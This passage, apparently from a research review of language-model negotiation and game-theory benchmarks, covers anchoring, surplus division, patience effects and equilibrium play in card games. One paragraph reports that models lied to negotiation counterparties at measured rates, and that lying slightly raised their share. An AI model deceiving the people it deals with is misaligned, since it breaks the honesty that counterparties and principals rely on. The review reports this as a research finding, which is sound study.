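Real prices vary, which weakens this effect. If the opening and final prices varied independently around 50 and 45 with a standard deviation of 3, the correlation would be roughly 0.6. With a standard deviation of 5, it would be roughly 0.4. So the conversion probably explains part of the reported correlations, but we can't tell how much without the original prices. Because of the conversion, the reported correlations also can't be compared with the 0.716 that Bianchi and colleagues found for GPT-4 using unconverted prices.

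The effect of temperature suggests that some of the anchoring is real. Claude's correlation between opening and final prices rose from 0.71 at temperature 0 to 0.90 at temperature 1. If higher temperatures only added independent randomness to both prices, the correlation should fall, so a rise makes more sense if final prices follow the openings, including unusual ones. The increase is also unlikely to be chance if each temperature had 100 games. Gemini's correlation barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.92.

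Stronger evidence comes from Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, who had two agents negotiate ten terms of a car purchase, including the price, the model and the warranty. Each agent had private weights setting how much it should care about each term. Across 123 deals for a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price either agent proposed, but was only weakly related to the weight either agent had been given for price. This analysis used actual prices, so it avoids the conversion problem. The main experiments used Qwen3-235B, and the researchers repeated them with DeepSeek-R1.

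Ignorance of the other side's priorities does not seem to explain the result. When the researchers gave only the seller a ranked summary of the buyer's priorities, the buyer's average score rose from 0.650 to 0.719 and the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. A score of 0 is no better than walking away, and 1 is a party's ideal deal. In their written reasoning, the agents often identified the other side's priorities correctly. Cosentino and colleagues argue that the agents failed to turn this knowledge into useful trades and relied instead on the concrete numbers in the conversation.

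Even this doesn't prove that high opening offers cause higher final prices, because a seller that opens high may also concede slowly. A link between opening and final prices could also be rational, because a buyer who doesn't know the seller's cost may take a high opening offer as a sign that the cost is high.

An experiment could separate these explanations. NegotiationArena saves each game in a form that researchers can edit and rerun, so they could change only the seller's first offer. For example, if the seller's cost is 40 and the buyer's limit is 60, they could randomly set the first offer to 52 or 58. If the higher offer raised the average final price by 3, each extra unit in the offer would add half a unit to the price. The researchers could then tell the buyer that a random number generator had picked the offer. A rational buyer would stop treating it as information about the seller's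 cost, so any remaining effect would be better evidence of a bias.

If Claude, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek all give too much weight to the first number, they share the habit, so anchoring alone is not a strategic signature. They might still differ in how strongly they anchor, and the same experiment would measure that.

### Is it a mistake to open at 50?

The opening offers clustered at a few round numbers, especially 50, even though the seller's cost ranged from 20 to 40. Ríos and colleagues call this "semantic anchoring". They argue that the models were choosing familiar numbers instead of calculating an offer from the cost, and that opponents might be able to exploit this predictability.

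However, 50 may have been a focal point in this experiment. No seller had a cost above 40 and no buyer had a limit below 60, so a deal at 50 always gave each side at least 10. The average cost was 30 and the average limit was 70, so the average midpoint was also 50. If both sides had expected to trade at 50, every negotiation would have ended in a deal, and the two roles would have earned the same on average.

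The models didn't know the ranges, so they couldn't have worked this out, and the experiment may have suited a habit they already had. The case for 50 is also weaker as an opening price than as a final price. A seller facing a buyer who would pay 75 gives up a lot by starting at 50, especially if the buyer then bargains down to 45. Starting at 70 might get the seller more, but might also lose some deals with buyers who have lower limits.

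Shifting the ranges of costs and limits would help show what the models are doing. If costs ran from 60 to 80 and limits from 100 to 120, an opening of 50 would be below every seller's cost and clearly a mistake for a seller trying to make money. A price of 90 would always fall between the seller's cost and the buyer's limit. Sellers who switched to 90 or 100 would be adapting a preference for round numbers to the situation, which might reduce their profit only slightly and could make agreement easier.

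### How did the models split $100?

In the Ultimatum game, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned the most as proposer against every responder. The table shows the proposer's average payoff in dollars, counting failed negotiations as zero. The overall averages are calculated from the study's results.

| Proposer | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro | Against GPT-4.1 | Against GPT-4.1 mini | Against GPT-4o | Against Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Average |
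|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.00 | 71.75 | 83.35 | 73.45 | 67.45 | 73.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.50 | 65.05 | 73.30 | 62.80 | 56.50 | 62.83 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 58.00 | 63.25 | 57.35 | 66.75 | 60.10 | 61.09 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 55.90 | 59.40 | 67.60 | 59.65 | 59.35 | 60.38 |
| GPT-4o | 53.55 | 56.05 | 61.00 | 61.75 | 48.15 | 56.10 |

As the proposer, Gemini averaged $83.35 against GPT-4.1 mini, a result Ríos and colleagues highlight as an example of a stronger model taking advantage of a weaker one. Gemini also averaged $73 against its own copy, so most of its advantage over an even split came from being the proposer and from how it played that role. Perhaps another $10 came from the weaker opponent.

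The other results don't form a clear ranking by strength. GPT-4.1 mini earned slightly more as a proposer than Claude, and $5 more than GPT-4o. But it was a weak responder and gave up large shares to both Gemini and GPT-4.1.

Individual numbers in the table are quite uncertain. Bianchi and colleagues reported margins of error of about $2.50 to $9 for their Ultimatum averages, which used 60 games per pair. With 20 games per pair and similar variation, the margins would be about $4 to $16, so the $10 difference between Gemini's results against GPT-4.1 mini and against itself could be due to chance. Gemini's overall lead of $11 over the next proposer is more convincing, since it combines results against all five opponents and Gemini did best against each of them.

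Whether this lead departs from rational play depends on the benchmark. In the original rules, the responder can only accept or reject on the last turn, so the proposer makes the final offer. If both players care only about money, backward induction gives the proposer $99 or $100. Gemini was the most rational proposer by this standard and the others gave away too much, but Gemini was also the least fair if the benchmark is an even split.

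Ríos and colleagues write that people commonly associate equilibrium play in such negotiations with rational and fair outcomes. In this game, the two standards conflict. A stronger model that takes $83 of the $100 may worry anyone the weaker model represents, but the result isn't evidence that better reasoning leads away from equilibrium.

Bianchi and colleagues found that proposers kept a larger share as the prize grew, although the recommended strategy stays the same. A model may therefore divide $1 million differently from its average at $100.

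### Why would anyone lose at Resource Exchange?

Resource Exchange is a zero-sum game under the study's scoring, since every item one player gains, the other loses. Either player can guarantee a score of at least zero by refusing any trade in which it would give more items than it receives. Two players who care only about their totals should therefore finish with equal scores, either by swapping equal numbers of items or by not trading. A player who gives more items than it receives has either made a mistake or wanted something other than a higher total.

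The goal in the original prompt is to maximize total resources, with a note that more resources are generally better. But both research teams say they kept this goal general on purpose, and they expected that some models might try to diversify. Bianchi and colleagues saw GPT-4 offer 10 X for 3 Y to get a more varied portfolio. The scoring counts this trade as a loss of 7 items, although a player with plenty of X and little Y might be happy with it.

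A different goal can be hard to tell from a mistake even when a model's output includes its reasoning. In another example from the paper, GPT-4 wrote that a trade would take it from 30 items to 29 and called this an improvement. Its goal might have been a better mix of items, or it might have failed to compare the two numbers. Researchers could check by stating in the prompt that an X and a Y are worth the same and that only the total counts. If the lopsided trades disappeared, the models had probably been pursuing a different goal.

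The losses in the new study were small. When Gemini went first, it gained an average of 0.43 items per game across the five opponents, while the other four models lost an average of between 0.69 and 0.87 when they went first. Ríos and colleagues compare Gemini's advantage to "severe outcome asymmetry", but the difference is only a little over one item, and each player starts with 30. Gemini was the only outlier on this measure, and the other four models had very similar averages, which is less divergence than the study's general conclusion suggests.

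Win rates make the contest look more one-sided because they ignore the size of a win and appear to leave out ties. For example, when Claude went first against Gemini, Gemini won every game that had a winner, but its average gain was 0.35 items. Many of the averages for individual pairs may not differ reliably from zero. In Bianchi and colleagues' version, the margins of error ranged from 0.5 to 1.2 items with 60 games per pair, equivalent to about 0.9 to 2.1 items with 20 games.

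Some pairs played almost exactly as the theory recommends. When Gemini played its own copy, the second player never won and averaged a score of zero, so every game must have ended in a tie. When Gemini went first against Claude, Claude lost by an average of 0.05 items, or one item over 20 games. Claude lost by more when it went first, so the two models did not play identically, but both could come very close to the right result in a game that has one.

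## Does a more capable model create more value, or take more of it?

NegotiationArena's games mostly test how models divide a gain. Real contracts usually have terms besides the price, such as quantity or delivery date, and two parties can agree on terms that waste much of the possible gain. A more capable model might find terms that are better for both sides, claim a larger share for its own side, or both.

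*When LLM Agents Negotiate*, by Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu, measures these effects separately. The study covers 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, which develops Qwen. Each provider has a model in each of three tiers of size or capability: flagship, mid-tier and baseline.

### A contract with two numbers

A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They have to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Demand is either high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40, with a standard deviation of 10 in both cases. Only the buyer knows which it is, and the seller starts out thinking both are equally likely.

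The quantity determines the surplus. An extra unit costs $30 and brings in $60 if it sells, so it is worth making when its chance of selling is at least 50%. The best order is 80 units when demand is high, which creates an expected surplus of about $2,161, and 40 units when demand is low, which creates about $961. The payment only divides this surplus. For 80 units, a payment of $3,480 would give each side about $1,080.

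A compromise order of 60 units would reduce the surplus by 17% if demand is high and by 38% if demand is low.

A buyer with high demand has a reason to hide it, because a seller who expects a small surplus will ask for less. A buyer with low demand may have to prove it by ordering slightly fewer than 40 units, because a high-demand buyer would lose too much by doing the same.

The two sides alternate offers for up to ten rounds and can attach messages to them. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. Each round of delay multiplies a side's profit by its discount factor, and both sides know both factors. With a factor of 0.4, a deal in the third round is worth 16% of its first-round value. The prompt also includes the profit formulas and a rule against accepting a loss, but no suggested strategy.

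The benchmark is a Bayesian equilibrium that builds on a 2015 analysis by Feng, Lai and Lu. If the buyer makes the first offer, the seller accepts it. If the seller goes first, a high-demand buyer accepts, while a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts. Agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average. The 2015 analysis covered only games in which the seller goes first. Liang and Xu derived an equilibrium for games in which the buyer goes first but didn't show that it is the only one, so a departure from the benchmark in those games isn't necessarily a mistake.

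### Stronger models write better contracts

In the main experiment, each model played 240 negotiations in self-play. The efficiency figures here ignore the cost of delay.

| Tier | Model | Efficiency | Average rounds | Loss-making deals | Buyer's surplus share |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagship | GPT-5.2 | 98.2% | 2.68 | 0.0% | 37.9% |
| Flagship | Gemini-3-Pro | 99.8% | 3.31 | 0.0% | 53.9% |
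| Flagship | Qwen3-Max | 98.7% | 3.75 | 0.0% | 91.4% |
| Mid-tier | GPT-5-mini | 94.0% | 2.43 | 0.0% | 41.9% |
| Mid-tier | Gemini-3-Flash | 99.1% | 3.11 | 0.0% | 51.4% |
| Mid-tier | Qwen3-32B | 96.1% | 3.26 | 1.7% | 66.8% |
| Baseline | GPT-4o-mini | 84.6% | 3.40 | 36.2% | 39.8% |
| Baseline | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 98.7% | 2.45 | 2.9% | 44.3% |
| Baseline | Qwen2.5-14B | 89.8% | 2.48 | 20.0% | 52.7% |

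Average efficiency rose from 91.0% in the baseline tier to 96.4% in the mid-tier and 98.9% among flagships. Pairs reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations, so most of the lost efficiency came from choosing the wrong quantity rather than from failing to agree.

Deals in which one side loses money fall even more sharply, from 19.2% in the baseline tier to 0.6% and then to zero. These deals reflect failures to do arithmetic or follow instructions. In one case, a low-demand buyer offered $2,400 for 40 units and said this left a small profit, although the expected revenue was $2,161. In another, a seller offered 45 units for $900 and claimed this covered its costs, which were $1,350.

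It is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to capability itself. The baseline models are also a generation older, and GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B don't reason at length before answering, whereas the other seven do. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a baseline model that does reason, did about as well as the flagships.

A comparison within one generation suggests that size matters too. Efficiency rises from 94.1% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 96.1% for the 32-billion-parameter model and 98.7% for the still larger Max, while the share of loss-making deals falls from 5.4% to 1.7% and then to zero. But raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort from low to high made no reliable difference to efficiency before counting the cost of delay.

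### Stronger models still take too long

The flagships took 3.25 rounds on average, further from the benchmark of 1.25 than the mid-tier models (2.93) and the baseline models (2.75). This delay cancelled their advantage in finding good terms. After the deduction for waiting, efficiency was 65.3% for flagships, 68.0% for mid-tier models and 65.4% for baseline models, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium. Gemini-2.5-Flash was the most efficient at 79.3% and Qwen3-Max the least at 50.8%.

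One cause of the delay might be the sellers' opening offers, which averaged 60.5 units. This is almost exactly midway between 80 and 40, the right quantities for the two kinds of buyer, so it suits neither. The equilibrium requires an offer that suits only one of them. But negotiations took just as long when the buyer went first, even though buyers opened close to the right quantities, at 77.8 and 41.6 units. Most of the delay in those games must therefore have come from haggling over the payment.

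The models did respond to the cost of waiting. When Liang and Xu removed every mention of it from the prompt, the average number of rounds rose from 3.39 to 4.02. GPT-5.2 also settled faster when it reasoned more, taking 2.95 rounds at low effort and 2.53 at high effort, which is still about twice the benchmark.

### Who gets the surplus?

Buyers received about 40% of the surplus in self-play between OpenAI's models, 50% between Google's and 70% between Alibaba's. Liang and Xu interpret these averages as provider profiles.

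Alibaba's models fit this interpretation poorly. Their buyer shares range from 53% to 91%, and that 38-point range is wider than the 30-point gap between Alibaba's and OpenAI's averages. Qwen2.5-14B's result is very close to Gemini-3-Pro's and far from Qwen3-Max's. OpenAI's three models are more alike, at 38% to 42%, but the evidence overall better supports signatures of individual models than a lasting style for each provider.

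The flagships' shares were stable when the researchers changed the set-up, which is good evidence that the differences between these models persist. When the models exchanged only numbers and no messages, the buyer's share was 41% for GPT-5.2, 50% for Gemini-3-Pro and 91% for Qwen3-Max, all within 4 points of the original results. Removing the cost of delay changed the three shares by less than 2 points compared with games in which both sides had a discount factor of 0.9.

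GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model in the study, was far less consistent. Its buyer share was 20% when both factors were 0.9, 64% without messages and 67% when the resale price was $120. It may therefore not have a stable way of dividing the surplus.

### Patience matters, but less than theory predicts

As in Rubinstein's model, the more patient side should get more. The models moved in the right direction, but not far enough:

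| Buyer's discount factor | Seller's discount factor | Buyer's share in equilibrium | Buyer's average share in self-play |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51% | 52% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 25% | 51% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13% | 40% |

Liang and Xu describe this as compression toward equal division. That description may fit some models, but the last row combines very different results. With an impatient buyer and a patient seller, the buyer got 23% in self-play between OpenAI's models, 29% between Google's and 68% between Alibaba's. The first two shares lie between the equilibrium and an even split, while the third is well above an even split. Alibaba's models also ignored other relevant information. When the researchers raised the seller's initial probability of high demand from 30% to 70%, the buyer's share fell from 31% to 19% for Google's models and from 28% to 20% for OpenAI's,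 but stayed near 70% for Alibaba's.

In the study, patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in buyer shares, but the analysis explained only 15% of the total variation, so this doesn't show that little else matters. The analysis considered only patience, capability tier, the buyer's type and who went first, and left out the provider and the individual model.

Those omissions matter. The nine models' average shares have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, compared with 11 for the averages in the four patience conditions. The comparison is rough because the averages may include loss-making deals that the original analysis excluded. Still, an analysis that included the model as a variable would probably find that it mattered at least as much as patience.

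In these experiments, the prompt sets patience with a number, the discount factor, which a firm can choose strategically. When a seller's true discount factor was 0.7, stating 0.9 gave the highest average profit for seven of the nine models.

### Why self-play doesn't show who would win

In self-play, a buyer's share of the surplus depends on how tough the model is as both buyer and seller. A tough model and a mild one can therefore each split the surplus evenly with a copy of itself, but the tough one will take more when they bargain with each other.

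The results for the three flagships show how this works. The table gives the buyer's share for every pairing, including self-play:

| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

Qwen3-Max got more as a buyer than the other two models did, whichever model was selling, but it also gave away the most as a seller. When it bargains with itself, a tough buyer faces a soft seller, which produces the buyer's extreme share of 91%. Against other models, its strength as a buyer partly offsets its weakness as a seller.

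Gemini-3-Pro came out ahead overall. Its share was 54% when buying from GPT-5.2 and 57% when selling to it. Swapping the roles of two flagship models changed the buyer's share by 7 points for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, 11 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, and 18 for Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max.

Liang and Xu describe Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest buyer because its average share in cross-play was 67%, compared with 60% for Qwen3-Max. But Gemini-3-Pro's average includes purchases from Qwen3-Max, the softest seller, which did not buy from itself in cross-play. When both bought from GPT-5.2, Qwen3-Max got 59% and Gemini-3-Pro 54%. Qwen3-Max's deals took slightly longer, so the deduction for delay would reduce this advantage.

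Adding an entry's row average to its column average and subtracting the average of the whole table gives a close estimate of that entry. For Gemini-3-Pro selling to Qwen3-Max, the estimate is 52.7 + 70.6 − 60.7 = 62.6%, and the actual share is 61.2%. All nine estimates are within 3 points of the actual shares. Each flagship therefore seems to have one level of toughness as a buyer and another as a seller, and the specific pairing has little further effect. Three models are too few to establish a general rule, but if the pattern holds more widely, researchers may not need to test every pairing.

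Cross-play also reduced the value that Qwen3-Max created. Efficiency was 92% when it sold to GPT-5.2 and 94% when it sold to Gemini-3-Pro, but about 98% or higher in the other four pairings. A model that writes nearly perfect contracts with a copy of itself may do worse with a different partner.

### Does upgrading your own model help?

Among one provider's models, a stronger model seems to take more of the value. Liang and Xu tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini as both buyer and seller. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.2 as the seller raised the seller's share by 7 or 14 points, depending on the buyer. Making the same replacement for the buyer raised the buyer's share by 10 points against GPT-5-mini and 3 against GPT-5.2, though the 3-point difference could easily be due to chance.

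Anthropic found a similar advantage in Project Deal, whose results it published in April 2026. The company ran four markets. Employees carried out the deals made in one, and the other three were for comparison. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, represented everyone in two of the markets. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

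For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial in a market with a median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The estimates may be biased, because the agents also chose whom to trade with, and Opus may have been better at finding promising buyers and sellers.

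People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each in the mixed markets. This doesn't show that Opus created more value overall, because an agent that secured a popular item may have beaten another agent to it. Of the 782 deals across the four markets, 186 came from the one whose deals employees carried out, where Opus represented everyone. The other three markets averaged 199 deals, but one of them was also all Opus, so these totals don't show whether Opus created more value.

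Participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale where 4 was the fairest score. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 Haiku's, a difference that could be due to chance.

Both tests compare models from the same provider, and the effect of capability across providers is less clear. Liang and Xu argue that a provider's profile can override capability, citing Qwen3-Max's weakness as a seller, but their cross-play between providers used only flagships. To test the claim, they would also need to match one provider's flagship against another's weaker models.

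They also suggest that a stronger buyer may not earn its owner more, because GPT-4o-mini earned more as a buyer than GPT-5.2 did at a resale price of $120. This comparison has the same problem as others based on self-play. The GPT-4o-mini buyer faced a GPT-4o-mini seller, so the result may only show that this seller was easy to beat.

### A wider field and harder contracts

Zhu and colleagues tested 13 models on cases adapted from business-school courses. In one, a recruiter and a candidate negotiate salary, start date, location and other terms. They value these terms differently, so they create value when each concedes on the terms that matter more to the other.

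In self-play on this case, GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Grok-4 realised 94% to 96% of the possible surplus, compared with 87% for 23 pairs of MBA students. Claude Opus 4.5 realised only 80%, significantly less than the students. Strong general models did not all write good contracts, even though the flagships in the supply game were nearly perfect. In the supply game, a model can calculate the single best quantity from the prompt, but in this case each side has to discover what the other wants.

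Some models improved a lot when the researchers added a tool that tracks what the other side seems to want and another that plans each round. Opus 4.5 rose from 80% to 90% and Grok-3 from 85% to 96%, while the top three barely changed. The range across all 13 models shrank from 21 points to 11.

These figures include only negotiations that ended in a verified deal, which makes some of the gains misleading. Gemini-2.5-Flash's efficiency rose from 75% to 86%, but its verified deals fell from 20 out of 20 to 12. If negotiations without a verified deal count as zero, its efficiency fell from 75% to 52%. By the same measure, Grok-3's efficiency fell from 81% to 72%, while Opus 4.5's still rose, from 76% to 90%.

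The cross-play rankings depended heavily on what the models were negotiating. Opus 4.5 came first in the cases with several terms, although its lead over the next few models was within the margin of error, and 11th when the models negotiated only a price. GPT-5 was clearly the best at haggling over a price but came fourth in the other cases, where several models had similar scores. It also beat trained students at haggling, taking 60% of the surplus on average, but had no reliable advantage or disadvantage when it negotiated a job offer with them.

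Being good at creating value did not guarantee a large share of it. Gemini-2.5-Flash had the lowest efficiency in self-play but ranked fourth overall in cross-play, ahead of Gemini-3-Pro. Accurate arithmetic did not guarantee a larger share either. In the cases with several terms, GPT-5.2 calculated payoffs correctly every time and Grok-3 only 15% of the time, yet both got about half of the surplus.

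The models also differed in how often they lied, according to a language model that judged the transcripts. Across all the cross-play cases, the rate was 40% for Gemini-3-Pro and 11% for Grok-4. But when a negotiation was only about price, the rate for o4-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model, rose from 6% to 47%, while Gemini-3-Pro's fell from 48% to 24%. A model's honesty in one kind of negotiation may therefore not predict its honesty in another. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share, but Zhu and colleagues did not test whether the lies caused this.

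### Which part converges?

In the supply game, the spread between models changes with capability in opposite ways for efficiency and for shares. These are the gaps between the highest and lowest model in each tier:

| Tier | Gap in efficiency | Gap in buyer's surplus share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 14.1 points | 12.9 points |
| Mid-tier | 5.1 points | 24.9 points |
| Flagship | 1.6 points | 53.5 points |

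The models converge in how much value they create, before subtracting the cost of delay. We would expect this when there is a best quantity to find, whether the models converge because of size, newer training or the ability to reason before answering. But their shares of that value move further apart. Qwen3-Max accounts for most of the widening, though the gap between OpenAI's and Google's models also grows, from 4.5 points in the baseline tier to 9.5 and then 16 in the next two. Each tier has only one model per provider, so this is weak evidence that shares generally diverge as models improve, but there is no sign that they converge.

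Choosing a stronger model is therefore a sensible way to avoid bad contracts, but a model that does well in one role may not do well in the other. Based on these results, a firm might use Qwen3-Max to buy but would do better with GPT-5.2 or Gemini-3-Pro to sell.

Even a perfect negotiator needs to know what its owner wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), Claude agents traded books on behalf of employees after a short chat about their tastes. When pairs of books were compared, the agent's preference matched its owner's 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about their owners.

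## Do stronger models play alike when a game has one right answer?

In two-player zero-sum games, the strongest models now get almost the same results as each other and as perfect play. This is the best evidence that models converge as they become more capable. The minimax theorem shows that each of these games has a value that a perfect player can guarantee, so there is a right result, just as there was a best quantity in the supply contract. But strong models still make some different moves, and most of these models are more predictable than a perfect player would be.

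### Games that no model has seen

A model can do well at a famous game by remembering the answer. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that scored perfectly on textbook games. When they replaced these with unnamed tables of random payoffs, the model came close to equilibrium in only 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five, even counting the best of four attempts. This is weak evidence about much larger models, but it shows why a test needs new games.

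Shadarevian and colleagues built GENSTRAT, which combines decks, betting rounds, auctions, secret peeks and scoring rules into new card games and writes a rulebook for each. It rejects games that run too long or favor one seat under random play. Of 12,351 candidates, 2,000 passed, and the researchers picked 50 that differed as much as possible from one another.

In one of these games, each player gets three cards from a deck of eight, starts with ten chips and pays three to enter. Between betting rounds, a player can risk a chip to look at one of the opponent's cards. The higher total wins, but each king subtracts three points and a pair of jacks adds three. A model is very unlikely to have memorized the solution, though general knowledge of poker may help.

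Twelve models played 40,412 matches. Each match was a single deal. The models had no memory of earlier deals and didn't know who they were playing. A model's rating is its average lead in chips over an average opponent. GPT-6 Astra had the highest rating at +0.72, followed by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro at about +0.63, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.1 at +0.45.

The top six models are within 0.27 chips of each other. The next five span 0.71 chips, and Llama 3.3 70B is another two chips below them. This is convergence in payoffs, because the stronger models' results are closer together than the weaker models'.

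### How close is this to perfect play?

Similar ratings could also mean that the top models share weaknesses. To check, the researchers calculated equilibrium strategies for 27 of the games and had ten models play against them. The five frontier models broke even, averaging −0.004 chips per deal, while the three weakest lost 0.88. The margin of error for the frontier models was about a quarter of a chip, so they may have had a disadvantage too small for this test to detect.

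The researchers also scored 66,306 individual decisions from the tournament. A decision's regret is the number of chips it gives up compared with the best available action, assuming both sides play the rest of the deal perfectly. GPT-6 Astra had zero regret in 99.1% of its decisions. The frontier models as a group had zero regret in 98% of their decisions on the easiest third of the games and 93% on the hardest third, compared with 89% and 69% for the weakest models. However, the researchers could score only two of the 16 games in the hardest third because the others were too large to solve, so we don't know how close any model comes to perfect play in the other 14.

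### Do strong models make the same moves?

In 25,489 cases, at least two models had answered exactly the same prompt. Models in the same capability tier agreed more often than other pairs, even after Shadarevian and colleagues controlled for which lab trained them. Models from the same lab agreed no more often than models from different labs.

Part of the tier effect is expected, because tiers group models with similar ratings, and models that find the best move will agree whenever there is only one. The lack of a lab effect is more informative, because a lasting lab style should have made models from the same lab agree more often.

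When GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose different actions in a solved game, both actions were optimal 83% of the time. In those cases, each model could have its own habit without getting a worse result, at least against a perfect opponent.

*MINDGAMES* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Colonel Blotto, where two players divide their forces among several battlefields. The three best entrants gave very similar replies, while lower-ranked ones differed much more. This is weaker evidence because the paper compared the overall text of the replies instead of matching moves in identical positions.

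### Where strong models still differ

The models' results differ more on harder games. The gap between the best and worst ratings was 3.3 chips across all 50 games and 5.6 chips on the eight hardest. Part of this increase comes from higher stakes, and adjusting for typical payoff size lowers the ratio between the two gaps from 1.7 to 1.35. The gap among the top six models also grew, from 0.27 chips to 0.80, though those models' margins of error overlap.

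The most important source of difficulty was how much a move's value depended on cards and choices still to come. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4 gained most on games where this dependence was strong, while Gemma 4 31B did relatively well when private information mattered more. Among ten models tested on six new games outside the betting family, Claude Fable 5.1 came first in a board game and third in a market game, but between sixth and eighth in three card games. Each of these results comes from only 30 to 36 pairs of matches, so the exact ranks are uncertain.

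Two models can also do the same analysis and still play differently if two moves are equally good. In one game with only a jack, a queen and a king, the rules reveal who has the queen. In equilibrium, the other player always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack 9 times in 13. So of every 22 bets, 13 come from the king and 9 from the jack, which makes calling and folding equally good for the player with the queen.

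GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra both worked this out. GPT-5.4 folded the queen, which happened to be right because its opponents almost never bluffed. Astra bluffed with the jack, which is correct against a perfect opponent. But it knew nothing about Llama, which always called, and it lost six chips each time. Astra was below average in this game despite having the highest overall rating.

The minimax guarantee doesn't apply with more than two players. In *Poker Arena* (2026), seven frontier models played 50 tournaments at the same table. Claude Opus 4.6 won 15,730 chips overall and Kimi K2 lost 12,558. The other five models' totals were small enough to be due to chance, so even here the results don't show seven distinct levels of skill.

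### Why a predictable player can still break even

Some games require players to randomize. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins $1 if the coins match, and the other wins $1 if they don't. In equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time. Choosing at random with particular probabilities is called a mixed strategy.

Suppose the first player always shows heads. Against an opponent who follows the equilibrium, this player breaks even, as a perfect player would. But an opponent who notices the habit can show tails every time and win $1 per round. A test against equilibrium play can't detect this weakness, because the equilibrium strategy doesn't exploit an opponent's habits.

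Shadarevian and colleagues therefore looked separately at decisions where the equilibrium requires a mix of actions, and gave models the same prompt ten times. GPT-6 Astra changed its answer in only 9% of these situations. GPT-5.4 came closest to the right mix, and its remaining error could be due to chance.

Opponents could gain little from this predictability in these card games. An opponent who knew a model's habits at these decisions could win roughly 0.02 chips per deal from GPT-6 Astra, an average of 0.06 from the top tier, and 0.13 from the weakest models. These figures assume that the model plays perfectly everywhere else. No opponent in the tournament could learn such habits, because every match was a single anonymous deal.

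Language models can exploit an opponent's patterns when a game is repeated. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than humans at repeated rock-paper-scissors because they spotted and exploited these patterns much earlier.

### A game in which the large prize is a distraction

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, studied a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes. In the table, the first number in each cell is Row's prize in dollars and the second is Column's:

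| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---:|---:|
| Row plays Top | 80, 10 | 10, 20 |
| Row plays Bottom | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

This game has only one equilibrium, although it isn't zero-sum. Row plays Top half the time, which gives Column an average of $15 from either action. Column plays Left one time in eight, which gives Row an average of $18.75 from either action. If Row's $80 prize fell to $20, only Column's mix of actions should change. The right answer is easy to miss because each player's mix depends on the other player's prizes.

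Foster tested three open models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). None of the commercial models is its provider's strongest. The large prize was two, four or eight times the smallest. Each prompt had 12 versions, with different letters and orders for the actions. The models made each decision in a new conversation about a one-time game, and the prompt didn't tell them to randomize. In one condition, they could also request random numbers between 0 and 1.

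These results cover the game in the table and versions with all prizes 10 or 100 times larger, played by models with reasoning switched on. An opponent's gain is how much more than the equilibrium payoff the opponent could earn by learning the model's habits, averaged over all the games and both roles.

| Model | Top as Row, no tool | Top as Row, with tool | Left as Column, no tool | Left as Column, with tool | Opponent's gain, no tool | Opponent's gain, with tool |
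|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.4% | 73.7% | 1.6% | 8.5% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.7% | 99.0% | 14.7% | 9.0% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 96.9% | 52.8% | 46.9% | 30.6% | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0% | 55.0% | 16.7% | 10.6% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5% | 58.3% | 23.1% | 15.6% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 78.1% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
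| Equilibrium | 50.0% | 50.0% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |

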